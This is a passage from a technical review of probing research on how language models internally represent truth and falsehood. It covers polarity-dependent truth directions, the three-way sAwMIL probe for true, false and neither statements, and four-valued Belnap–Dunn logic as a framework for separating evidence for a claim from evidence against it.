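If $t_P$ is a by-product of how a network processes negation, it should be strong during that processing and fade afterwards. Bürger and colleagues analysed a single layer, which for LLaMA3-8B was layer 12. They chose the layer where the distance between the averages for true and false statements was largest relative to the spread within each group. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation lies along each of the two directions at every layer of a later model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

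| Layer | Share along $t_G$ | Share along $t_P$ |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | larger than $t_P$ | declining |

These shares fit the reversal that Poulis and colleagues observed in layers 4 to 10. If the two directions are at right angles and the shares are proportional to their squared lengths, the cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions at layer 7 is (0.10 − 0.38) / (0.10 + 0.38), or about −0.58, which is close to the cosine in the worked example. At layer 12 the cosine is 0, so a probe trained on affirmative statements would do no better than chance on negated ones. From the middle layers on, the general direction dominates and the probes transfer.

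Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional plane reflects a transitional stage in the model's computation, with layer 12 in the middle of that stage. Their conclusion is also supported by the probes for simple facts, which learn differing directions in early layers but similar ones in late layers, as if the network had settled on a stable truth direction. On this evidence, the two-direction view fits the middle layers and the single-axis view fits the later ones.

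The two directions together account for about two thirds of the variation related to truth at layer 12, where they capture the most, and about half at layer 7. The remaining variation could be specific to particular topics, and the equation cannot represent such variation because it uses the same $t_G$ and $t_P$ for every topic.

Levinstein and Herrmann's probes are hard to fit into this timetable. They read roughly the last nine of LLaMA 30b's 60 layers, where the general direction should already dominate, but they still inverted. The choice of token probably doesn't explain this, since initial runs on the full stop gave much the same results. But LLaMA 30b is an older model, and its test facts were more varied than city locations, so it may have finished the transition later or not at all. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with two to nine billion parameters, so their timetable for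 Llama-3.1-8B may not apply to every network.

### Models that pass and fail the negation test

Probes do better on the negation test in some models than in others. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC exceeded 0.5, a lenient threshold because 0.5 is chance level.

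| Model, base and chat or instruct versions | Topics that transferred, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, both versions | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, both versions | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both versions | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

Bao and colleagues attribute the difference to the models rather than the probes. They compared four kinds of probe, including a difference-in-means direction and a small neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's. In the more capable models, all four gave nearly the same results. They also trained the probes on a Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. AUROC on statements about animals was between 0.50 and 0.58 in that model, compared with 1.0 in the trained one, so the probes were detecting something the trained model had learned. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that some weaker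 ones have no consistent truth direction.

The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow. All four kinds of probe learned only from affirmative statements, in which the general and polarity-dependent directions cannot be distinguished. Their agreement shows only that they share this limitation. A model with a good general direction would still fail the test if its polarity-dependent direction were stronger.

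Differences between layers could also explain some of the differences between models. Bao and colleagues tested each model at one layer, which was layer 12 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong at that layer in the instruct version, so their account would predict a mixed result like the base model's four topics out of six. Llama-3.1-70B might have scored better because it had passed the transition by layer 33, where Bao and colleagues tested it. Testing all the models at every layer would show whether weaker models lack a general direction or form one later.

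One small model has a working general direction and still fails the test. Vicidomini, an independent researcher, studied Qwen2.5-1.5B using facts written in all four forms: true and false, affirmative and negated. An axis fitted to affirmative statements at layer 14 had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. The affirmative and negated truth directions had a cosine of −0.415. But adding these two directions together gives an estimate of $t_G$, since

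$$(t_G + t_P) + (t_G - t_P) = 2t_G,$$

and this direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated facts that had not contributed to it. A model that Bao and colleagues' test would class as inconsistent therefore has a direction that works for negated statements too. It remains possible that this direction combines two features, one for each polarity.

Vicidomini also recovered the polarity-dependent direction, $t_P$, without telling the algorithm which statements contained "not". With affirmative and negated pairs mixed, the dominant direction in the differences between true and false statements had a cosine of 0.959 with $t_P$ and only 0.157 with $t_G$.

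The worked example shows why this happens. The affirmative pair differs by (2, 4) and the negated pair by (2, −4). The squared differences add up to 8 along the first coordinate and 32 along the second, so the method returns $t_P$, the longer of the two directions. This agrees with the negative cosine. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are at right angles, a cosine of −0.415 means that $t_P$ is about 1.6 times as long as $t_G$. Any method that looks for truth without labels faces the same risk, because the largest difference between true and false statements may lie along a direction whose sign reverses with negation.

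These polarity results come from one small model at two neighbouring layers near the middle of the network. Vicidomini selected layer 14 by how well it separated affirmative statements, and a strong $t_P$ improves that separation as much as a strong $t_G$ does. We therefore can't tell from these results whether the polarity-dependent direction fades in later layers of this model, as it does in Llama-3.1-8B.

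### Other changes that move the direction

A general truth direction should work across more than simple changes to a sentence like negation. Some of the best evidence for such a direction comes from arithmetic. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52". The probe had an average AUROC of 0.96 on affirmative, negated and paired statements about cities. The equations contain no cities and no "not", so the probe could not have learned associations between places or a correction for negation. By this layer, one direction seems to be enough for both affirmative and negated statements.

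The same probe did much worse on equations with two operations, and worse again on those with three. Training on two-operation equations did not help much, as the probe still scored below 0.65 on equations with three. Probes trained on city facts had a similar limit. Poulis and colleagues wrote statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on these statements reached an AUROC of 0.82 on others like them. A probe trained on lists of two cities was almost perfect on its own task but scored only 0.57 on lists of five.

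Performance drops as soon as the list has three cities. With two, the model can check whether both are in the named country, which is no harder than judging two facts joined by "and". With three or more, it has to count. Poulis and colleagues argue that an AUROC of 0.82 shows that the model can assess these statements, so the direction must be the reason for the failure to transfer. But they did not check whether the model answers such questions correctly, so part of the failure may still come from the model's assessment. If the model hasn't worked out the count, it has no judgment of the statement's truth for a probe to detect. Longer lists also make sentences longer, which could itself affect the activations.

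Bao and colleagues trained probes on all their single-fact statements, both affirmative and negated, and tested them on pairs of affirmative facts joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, all four kinds of probe transferred to both, though they did worse on "or" than on "and" for three of the topics. Combining two facts seems to leave the truth direction intact, unlike keeping a running count.

Instructions also change the direction, even when the statement stays the same. Poulis and colleagues turned the direction for simple facts by almost 90 degrees by putting the question "Is the following correct?" before the statement and the cue "Answer:" after it. Differently worded instructions produced similar directions, which suggests that asking for a judgement puts the model in a distinct state. However, when they kept the question but dropped "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the one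 found without any instruction. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with the meaningless words "Green table running bright", the direction still moved, but less than with the full prompt.

Much of the change therefore depends on the cue to answer. Plausibly, the probe picks up the model's upcoming reply at "Answer:" and an assessment of the sentence just read at the full stop. The equation lets the truth direction depend on polarity but not on a request for an answer, which also turns the direction. A full description would need another term for each such factor.

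### Facts the model does not know

Information about truth can also lie outside a single direction even when every sentence is affirmative. Vicidomini compared a single axis, computed from the differences between paired statements, with a logistic-regression probe that could use the whole activation. On 45 pairs of common facts that Qwen2.5-1.5B could reproduce, the axis had an AUROC of 0.938 and the probe 0.989. On 250 pairs from CounterFact, a dataset that includes obscure facts such as the native language of a minor historical figure, the axis scored 0.792 and the probe 0.854. The model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of the CounterFact facts, but this is a minimum because correct continuations with different wording may have been missed.

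Vicidomini proposes that a model concentrates the truth of a familiar fact on one direction and spreads the weaker signal of an unfamiliar one over many. But the gap between axis and probe grew only from 0.051 to 0.062. It grew to 0.203 when Vicidomini mixed CounterFact with TruthfulQA, which suggests that variety among the statements affects the gap more than whether the model knows them.

A comparison of 14 models gives mixed support for the interpretation. Vicidomini reports that the gap narrows within each model family as the share of known facts rises.

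| Model | CounterFact facts completed | Gap between axis and probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36% | 0.141 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 0.118 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28% | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 0.062 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38% | 0.051 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruct | 34% | 0.007 |
| Gemma-2-2B, base | 36% | 0.098 |
| Granite, 1B | 26% | 0.144 |
| Granite, 3B | 34% | 0.150 |

The Llama models follow the rule, as do all the Qwen models except the smallest. The Gemma and Granite models show the opposite pattern. Vicidomini had already withdrawn a stronger claim, that the gap always tracks knowledge, after discovering that one figure in an earlier table came from the mixed dataset. The size of the gap also depends on which token one measures. Without a final full stop, the last token is the answer word, and the average gap across six models falls from 0.094 to 0.016.

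The overlap between true and false statements is a firmer finding. On CounterFact, the two groups of activations lie close together compared with the spread within each. This is consistent with a single axis if unfamiliar claims have a weak signal and fall near the middle. But researchers had labelled every claim true or false, including those on which the model had little or no information. A third label is needed to test whether the model represents unfamiliar claims differently, because neither the equation, which sets $\tau$ to +1 or −1, nor a probe trained on these labels can show this.

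## The case for separate directions for true, false and neither

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added this third label in a paper first released in June 2025 and accepted at EMNLP 2026, a conference on language processing. They trained probes on statements that were true, false or neither. They concluded that truth and falsehood are not opposite ends of one axis, and that models carry a third signal for claims that are neither.

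Their definitions compare a model's support for a statement $\phi$ with its support for the negation $\neg\phi$, given everything the model learned in training, $K$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{true:}\quad & P(\phi \mid K) \geq \zeta\\
\text{false:}\quad & P(\neg\phi \mid K) \geq \xi\\
\text{neither:}\quad & P(\phi \mid K) < \zeta \ \text{ and }\ P(\neg\phi \mid K) < \xi
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose both thresholds, $\zeta$ and $\xi$, are 0.8. Some made-up levels of support would then give these verdicts:

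| Statement | Support for it | Support for its negation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 0.95 | 0.03 | true |
| Paris is in Japan | 0.03 | 0.95 | false |
| Staakess is in Marbate | 0.10 | 0.10 | neither |

The two kinds of support in the last row sum to 0.2. The probabilities of a statement and its negation must sum to one, so $P$ is better understood here as a measure of evidence. The definitions also allow a claim to pass both thresholds, which would make it a glut (both true and false). The paper has no fourth class for such claims, though some logics do.

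The experiments don't use the thresholds, because nobody can measure $P(\phi \mid K)$ directly in a model. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead took true and false statements from databases and used made-up names in the neither statements.

### Three assumptions they reject

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that earlier probes rest on three mistaken assumptions. One is that truth and falsehood lie on a single axis, which they write as

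$$P(\phi \mid K) = 1 - P(\neg\phi \mid K).$$

If truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one axis, any layer that carries a signal for truth must carry an equal and opposite signal for falsehood, and a model can't have low support for both a claim and its negation. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say there is little evidence for this symmetry, and cite Bürger and colleagues' two directions as evidence against it. Those directions only weakly support separate features for truth and falsehood, because the signal along each one reverses when a statement changes from true to false.

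They also object to treating a dataset's labels as a record of what the model knows, as in the example of Bissau. Even when a probe gives the right label, its score may have no clear meaning. A score of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain, or that the probe cannot separate true from false in that part of activation space. Converting the scores to a 0-to-1 range doesn't resolve this ambiguity.

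The remaining assumption is that the last token contains the truth signal. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing before "Latvia" can be true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad applied a difference-in-means probe for Llama-3-8B to every token, and it confidently assigned truth values to words such as "the" and "city". One example was a false statement followed by more text that ended in a question mark. The probe scored 0.39 at the statement's full stop, which correctly counts as false, but 0.95 at the question mark, which counts as true. A user who didn't know where the statement ended, and so used the last token's score, would wrongly classify it as true.

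### How the probe works

Their own probe, sAwMIL (Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning), treats a statement as a bag containing the activations of all its tokens. Only the bag has a label, so training has to identify which tokens carry the signal.

The method builds on the support-vector machine, or SVM. An SVM finds the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups of points, and its direction is at right angles to that boundary. To train a probe for "true", sAwMIL takes true statements as positive bags and all false and neither statements as negative bags. It then proceeds in three steps:

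1. A first SVM pushes every token in the negative bags to a score of −1 or lower. In a positive bag, it constrains only the average score. If one of $n$ tokens scores 1 and the others score −1, the average is $(2-n)/n$, so the SVM asks for at least this much. For a statement of eight tokens, the minimum is −0.75. The SVM can violate these limits at a cost.
2. The first SVM scores every token in the positive bags. A token becomes a positive example only if its score is in a chosen top fraction and it belongs to the part of the sentence that settles the truth value, such as "Latvia". All other tokens become negative examples.
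3. A second SVM ignores the bags and learns to separate the positive tokens from the negative ones. Its direction is the "true" direction.

The second step relies on the researchers' knowledge of where the answer appears in each sentence template. The finished probe doesn't need this information to classify a new statement.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad repeat the procedure for "false" and for "neither", each time against the other two classes. This gives three directions, and nothing in the method forces any two of them to be opposite. A softmax then combines the three scores into probabilities. It rescales each probe's score to a number $z_k$ and computes

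$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If the rescaled scores for true, false and neither are 2, 0 and −1, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the scores are 3, 3 and −2, true and false each get almost 0.5. The separate probes can therefore give high scores to both true and false, but the combined output shows only a tie between them.

The last stage, conformal prediction, decides which labels are plausible enough to keep. For each candidate label $y$, it computes how poorly the label fits:

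$$s_y = \frac{1 - (p_y - \max_{i \neq y} p_i)}{2}.$$

In the first example, $s$ is about 0.14 for "true" and 0.87 for "false". The method compares these values with the misfits of the correct labels in a separate calibration set. It keeps a label if more than about 10% of the calibration statements fit their correct labels at least as badly. The probe returns a label if it is the only one kept, and otherwise abstains.

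This procedure guarantees that the set of surviving labels contains the correct one at least 90% of the time on average, if the new statements resemble the calibration statements. It therefore doesn't cover a probe trained on cities and applied to medicines. "Correct" here means the label in the dataset, so the guarantee doesn't remove the mismatch between human labels and the model's knowledge, which Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad criticize in other probes.

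### Real facts and invented names

The data cover three subjects, with roughly equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements in each class.

| Dataset | True | False | Neither | Example of a neither statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. |
| Medical indications | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia. |
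| Word definitions | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging. |

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad made the statements that are neither true nor false by randomly pairing invented cities with invented countries. To invent names, they split real ones into short runs of letters, counted how often each run followed another, and generated new sequences with the same statistics. They then removed names that turned out to exist. For cities, a search of a geographical database reduced 500 candidates to 310, and web searches reduced these to 219.

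Training used about 55% of each dataset, calibration 20% and testing 25%. A statement and its negation always went into the same part, so the probe was never trained on one and tested on the other. An invented city could probably still appear in both training and test statements, paired with different countries, because the 876 affirmative statements used only 219 names.

The 16 models have between 3 and 14 billion parameters and come from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Seven are base models and nine are chat versions, including two versions of Llama 3 trained further on medical text.

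Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that all the statements are in English, express one relation between two things and use only a plain "not" for negation. They kept the statements simple so that their truth values would be clear. The results therefore don't show how the probe handles a claim with several parts, or one whose truth depends on context.

### How well the probes classify

The researchers scored the probes using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every label is right and about 0 for guessing. A probe that puts every statement in the largest class scores 0 on this measure, but can still have high accuracy.

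They compared sAwMIL with several other methods, including a difference-in-means probe and a three-way SVM. The difference-in-means probe was trained only on true and false statements, with conformal prediction added so that it could return "neither". The SVM was trained on the last token of true, false and neither statements. The averages across models below use each probe's best layer. The last three columns give scores on the two datasets that the probe did not train on.

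| Probe | Cities | Medicine | Words | Trained on cities, tested elsewhere | Trained on medicine, tested elsewhere | Trained on words, tested elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, last token | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Three-way SVM, last token | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| sAwMIL, all statements | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
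| sAwMIL, abstentions left out | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Both three-way probes did much better than the difference-in-means probe, partly because their training data included hundreds of statements labeled neither true nor false, while the difference-in-means probe's included none. Bürger and colleagues' TTPD classifier, which was also trained only on true and false statements, scored between 0.36 and 0.62 on new datasets.

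The two three-way probes are closer in performance than the headline scores make them appear, because those scores leave out every statement on which sAwMIL abstained, while the SVM had to label them all. In the chat version of Gemma-7B, for example, sAwMIL abstained on 35% of true medical statements and 35% of false ones. It scored 0.83 with abstentions excluded and 0.68 with every statement counted. Averaged over all the models with every statement counted, the SVM did slightly better on the subject it was trained on, and sAwMIL did slightly better on new subjects.

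An SVM that reads only the final token does about as well as a probe trained on the whole sentence, which weakens the case against using the last token. The full stop evidently carries most of the signal in these short statements. sAwMIL does better when a probe must search every token for the answer. Its scores barely change in that test, but the SVM's transfer scores fall to between 0.24 and 0.40. The SVM was never trained on the earlier tokens, and a high score at any one of them can decide the label. sAwMIL is therefore more useful for text in which nobody has marked where a claim ends.

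Training on word definitions gave the best transfer when every statement was counted, which Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad attribute to the definitions' wider range of topics. Transfer was better in chat models (0.77 on average) than in base models (0.68).

Asking the models directly worked much less well. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave them a multiple-choice question about each statement, and the average scores were 0.44 for cities, 0.29 for medicine and 0.13 for words. One of the medical Llama models answered "false" for 82% of the statements about invented cities and "true" for the rest. Yet sAwMIL used the same model's activations to classify practically all of these statements as neither, so the activations contained a distinction that was missing from the model's answers.

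### Where two-way probes put invented places

On the single-axis view, unfamiliar claims should fall near the midpoint, and conformal prediction can test this. Suppose 90% of the calibration statements lie at least 2 units on the correct side of a two-way probe's boundary. A new statement that scores 3 then gets the label "true", and one that scores −3 gets "false". A statement that scores 1 fits neither label well enough, so it counts as neither. If the probe is less accurate, statements near the boundary may fit both labels, and these also count as neither, so in both cases "neither" is a band around the boundary.

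Most statements about invented cities fell outside this band. The table shows how the two-way probes classified them in three models.

| Model | Probe | Called true | Called false | Called neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | difference in means | 7% | 66% | 27% |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | TTPD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, chat | difference in means | 79% | 19% | 2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, chat | TTPD | 98% | 2% | 1% |
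| Llama-3-8B, base | difference in means | 66% | 17% | 17% |
| Llama-3-8B, base | TTPD | 2% | 98% | 1% |

These are confident errors, so an auditor could not catch them by looking for scores near the boundary. They also don't consistently lean toward true or false. The one-layer model of Ravfogel and colleagues implies that claims about two invented places should score as true. That fits the chat version of Gemma-2-9B but not the base version. In Llama-3-8B, the two probes mostly give opposite labels, although they read different layers.

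Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that the two-way probes follow proxies that only partly reflect truth. But the probes' errors don't rule out a single truth axis. Suppose an activation has one coordinate for truth and another for how unfamiliar the names are. True statements about real places lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and statements about invented places at (0, 5). A probe along (1, 0.4) separates true from false perfectly but gives statements about invented places a score of 2, higher than the 1 it gives true statements. A probe along (1, −0.4) separates true from false equally well but gives statements about invented places −2. Both probes fit training data about real places equally well, so small differences between models or methods could determine how a probe scores statements about invented ones.

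### Does "neither" mean that the model doesn't know?

By definition, a "neither" statement lacks support for being true and for being false. A probe for "true" and a probe for "false" could identify such a statement if both gave it low scores, without a third direction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad make the stronger claim that models encode a distinct signal for "neither". Their evidence is a third probe that detects this signal and still works when the subject changes from cities to medicines or words.

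This transfer makes it unlikely that the probe only memorized certain invented names. But every statement labeled neither in all three datasets contains made-up names, and no true or false statement does. A signal that the model has not seen a name before would therefore transfer just as well as a signal that it has no evidence about a claim.

The medical results suggest that the first explanation accounts for much of the success. Many of the real drugs are obscure, and models of this size probably lack adequate information about some of them. A probe that detected missing evidence should therefore classify some statements about these drugs as neither. Yet across all 16 models, sAwMIL classified at most 1% of true medical statements and 2% of false ones that way. In Llama-3-8B, it classified 9% of the true medical statements as false and only 1% as neither, and abstained on another 12%.

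There are two reasons for caution about this evidence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad removed drugs whose names never appear in several large collections of text, so the models may have seen most of the remaining names. The training labels also marked every statement about a real drug as true or false, even if the model had learned nothing about that drug. The probe may therefore have learned to ignore signs of the model's ignorance whenever a name was real. That would repeat the mistake of using dataset labels in place of the model's knowledge.

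Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented names are only a stand-in for ignorance and need further validation. They suggest using statements about facts from after a model's training data ends. These could combine familiar names with unknown facts, such as the winner of a later election in a well-known country. If the "neither" probe also picked out these statements, it would be detecting more than unfamiliar words.

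In a follow-up study, *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) train a probe to separate true statements from all others and measure how far its boundary moves when they change the definition of truth. This lets them test where statements that are neither true nor false fall, while a dataset with only true and false statements leaves them out.

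### The angle between "true" and "false"

The most direct evidence against a single axis is the angle between the "true" and "false" directions. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad averaged the cosine of this angle across the 16 models for each dataset. They found that neither three-way probe gave exactly opposite directions, and that the directions from sAwMIL were further from opposite than those from the SVM.

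They also report that the pair has rank 2 for both methods, meaning that the two directions span two dimensions. This is not very informative, since any two directions that are not exactly on the same line have rank 2, even if their cosine is −0.9999.

Effective rank is more informative because it takes into account how evenly the two directions use those dimensions. The paper doesn't define the measure, but the usual definition starts from the singular values of the pair, which describe how far it extends along two perpendicular lines. For directions of length 1 with cosine $c$, these are $\sqrt{1+c}$ and $\sqrt{1-c}$. Dividing each by their sum gives two shares, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the effective rank is

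$$\exp(-p_1 \ln p_1 - p_2 \ln p_2).$$

The effective rank is 1 if both vectors lie on one line and 2 if their two singular values are equal. With a cosine of −0.5, the singular values are about 0.71 and 1.22, their shares of the sum are 0.37 and 0.63, and the effective rank is 1.93.

| Cosine | Effective rank |
|---|---|
| −1 | 1 |
| −0.99 | 1.28 |
| −0.9 | 1.62 |
| −0.82 | 1.73 |
| −0.5 | 1.93 |
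| 0 | 2 |

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report average effective ranks of 1.73 for the SVM (standard error 0.012) and 1.93 for sAwMIL (standard error 0.004). On this definition, the typical cosine between the "true" and "false" directions would be about −0.82 for the SVM and −0.5 for sAwMIL. These conversions are rough because they assume directions of equal length and use averages over many models. Another version of the measure, which uses squared singular values, would give cosines of about −0.53 and −0.27.

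The effective ranks make the two directions look more independent than the cosines do. On the usual definition, a value of 1.73 describes directions that are still strongly opposed, even though it seems close to 2. The value for sAwMIL departs more clearly from a single axis, although the "true" and "false" directions would still be partly opposed.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give more weight to sAwMIL's angle because they consider sAwMIL the better probe. That argument is much weaker when abstentions are counted, because the SVM, whose "true" and "false" directions are more strongly opposed, then classifies about equally well. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that steering along sAwMIL's "true" direction changed the models' outputs. This is evidence that the models use that direction, but not that "false" has a separate one. sAwMIL's angle might also come partly from the training task,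 because the "true" and "false" probes both had to reject "neither" statements and the uninformative early tokens of every sentence.

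## Logics that keep evidence for and evidence against apart

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probes give every claim one score for "true" and another for "false", and both scores can be low or both high. By the late 1970s, logicians had worked out rules for applying "not", "and" and "or" to such pairs. These rules make it possible to state precisely how two scores differ from a single axis.

In 1977, the logician Nuel Belnap described a computer that answers questions using data from several fallible sources. One source may report that a claim is true while another reports that it is false. Building on work by J. Michael Dunn, Belnap gave the computer four values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth Values* explains that these correspond to the four things the sources may have told the computer about a claim.

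| Value | What the sources have reported | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | only that the claim is true | 1 | 0 |
| F | only that the claim is false | 0 | 1 |
| B | both | 1 | 1 |
| N | neither | 0 | 0 |

B is called a glut and N a gap. A claim with the value T may still be false, because all the sources could be wrong. Logicians now call this system Belnap–Dunn logic. Jakl (2025), in *Four imprints of Belnap's useful four-valued logic in computer science*, traces the four alternatives to sixth-century Indian logic.

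### Rules for "not", "and" and "or"

Běhounek, Daňková and Dvořák (2023), in *Free Quantification in Four-Valued and Fuzzy Bilattice-Valued Logics*, calculate the two halves of each pair separately:

$$\begin{aligned}
\neg(a, b) &= (b, a)\\
(a, b) \wedge (c, d) &= (\min(a, c),\ \max(b, d))\\
(a, b) \vee (c, d) &= (\max(a, c),\ \min(b, d))
\end{aligned}$$

Negation swaps the pair, because evidence that Paris is in France is evidence against "Paris is not in France". For "and", support requires evidence for both parts, while evidence against either part counts against the whole. For "or", it is the other way round. These rules give the following tables:

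| Claim | Its negation |
|---|---|
| T | F |
| F | T |
| B | B |
| N | N |

| and | T | F | B | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | T | F | B | N |
| **F** | F | F | F | F |
| **B** | B | F | B | F |
| **N** | N | F | F | N |

| or | T | F | B | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | T | T | T | T |
| **F** | T | F | B | N |
| **B** | T | B | B | T |
| **N** | T | N | T | N |

The least obvious entry is that B and N give F. Suppose sources disagree about whether a drug is safe and report nothing about whether it is cheap. The denial that it is safe counts against "safe and cheap", and nothing supports the combination because no source has called the drug cheap.

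A single axis gives B and N the same midpoint score, so it cannot follow these rules. Joining two B claims with "and" should give the midpoint score, but joining a B claim with an N claim should give the score for F. The input scores are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only those scores cannot give both results.

### Contradictions and silence

In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose a database contains both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". The first implies that either Paris is in France or the Moon is made of cheese. The second rules out Paris being in France, so the Moon must be made of cheese. Belnap wanted a computer that would not draw such conclusions from a minor error in its data.

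In Belnap–Dunn logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion has evidence for it whenever all its premises do, so the values T and B both count as supported. If "Paris is in France" has the value B and the claim about the Moon has the value F, then the contradiction "Paris is in France and Paris is not in France" also has the value B. The contradiction is supported and the claim about the Moon is not, so the first does not imply the second. Logics in which a contradiction does not imply every claim are called paraconsistent.

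A logic is paracomplete if a claim may be neither true nor false, so "the claim or its negation" need not be true. If no source has mentioned Staakess, "Staakess is in Marbate" and its negation both have the value N, and joining them with "or" also gives N. Bílková, Frittella and colleagues (2024) point out in *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* that no formula is true in every case. This is because all the pairs are (0, 0) when the sources mention none of the claims, and the three rules never turn zeros into ones.

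Two older, simpler systems are special cases of this one. Ruling out gluts gives Kleene's strong three-valued logic, and ruling out gaps gives Priest's logic of paradox.

| Logic | Values | Does a contradiction imply everything? | Does "p or not p" always hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | T, F | yes | yes |
| Kleene | T, N, F | yes | no |
| Priest | T, B, F | no | yes |
| Belnap–Dunn | T, B, N, F | no | no |

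In Kleene's logic, a contradiction still implies everything because it can never have the value T, so there is no case where the contradiction is T and the conclusion is not.

Kleene's and Priest's logics have identical tables for "not", "and" and "or". They differ only in whether the middle value counts as supported. If F is 0, the middle value is ½ and T is 1, a single score $x$ can follow these tables, with "not" as $1 - x$, "and" as the smaller of two scores and "or" as the larger. A truth axis with a middle band could therefore represent either gaps or gluts, but not both.

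### Two orderings

The computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg introduced bilattices in the 1980s to generalize Belnap's four values. A bilattice orders the same values in two ways, by truth and by information. For pairs of evidence, the orderings are

$$\begin{aligned}
(a, b) \leq_t (c, d) &\quad\text{if } a \leq c \text{ and } b \geq d\\
(a, b) \leq_k (c, d) &\quad\text{if } a \leq c \text{ and } b \leq d.
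\end{aligned}$$

A claim ranks higher in the truth order when there is more evidence for it or less against it, so T is at the top and F at the bottom. It ranks higher in the information order when there is more evidence of either kind, so B is at the top and N at the bottom.

Fitting (2002), in *Bilattices Are Nice Things*, considers a group of people who may each call a sentence true, call it false, do both or decline to answer. The sentence's value is a pair of sets: the people who call it true and the people who call it false. If the group has only one member, the possible values are Belnap's four.

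The information order also provides two ways to combine reports. "Consensus" keeps only what both reports agree on, and what Fitting calls "gullibility" accepts everything in either. If one report gives T and the other F, consensus gives N and gullibility gives B.

The definition of a bilattice requires only two orderings of the same values and a negation that reverses the truth order and preserves the information order, so the values need not be pairs. Ginsberg built examples from pairs of sets, and Fitting showed that pairs from any two suitable scales also work. Conversely, every distributive bilattice has the same structure as a set of pairs, each with a positive and a negative part. "Distributive" means that the operations for combining values expand over one another, as multiplication does over addition. Jakl credits Rivieccio with extending this result to "interlaced" bilattices, in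 which combining two values with the same third value never reverses their order.

The theorem describes the structure of the values but doesn't determine how a network stores them. A network could store truth and information instead of evidence for and evidence against, because the two pairs differ only by a change of coordinates.

The two kinds of evidence can also have different scales. In one of Fitting's examples, evidence for a claim is either absent or conclusive, while evidence against it may be absent, weak or conclusive. One of the six resulting values is "true with doubts", the pair (1, ½), which means conclusive evidence for the claim and weak evidence against it. Negation can't swap the two entries, because evidence for a claim can't be weak in this example. If a language model had separate features for "true" and "false", they would also need comparable scales for negation to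 work by swapping them.

### Degrees of evidence

In *Qualitative reasoning in a two-layered framework*, Bílková, Frittella and colleagues (2022) extend the four values to pairs of numbers between 0 and 1. In a pair $(a, b)$, $a$ is the degree of evidence for a claim and $b$ is the degree of evidence against it. The difference $a - b$ measures truth and the sum $a + b$ measures information. Negation swaps the two numbers, which reverses the sign of the difference and leaves the sum unchanged.

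| Claim | Pair | Truth, $a - b$ | Information, $a + b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (0.95, 0.03) | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Paris is not in France | (0.03, 0.95) | −0.92 | 0.98 |
| Staakess is in Marbate | (0.10, 0.10) | 0 | 0.20 |
| A claim with strong evidence on both sides | (0.90, 0.90) | 0 | 1.80 |

If the sum is always 1, then $b = 1 - a$ and the difference is $2a - 1$, so one number determines the pair. This is the single-axis hypothesis, under which every claim carries the same amount of information.

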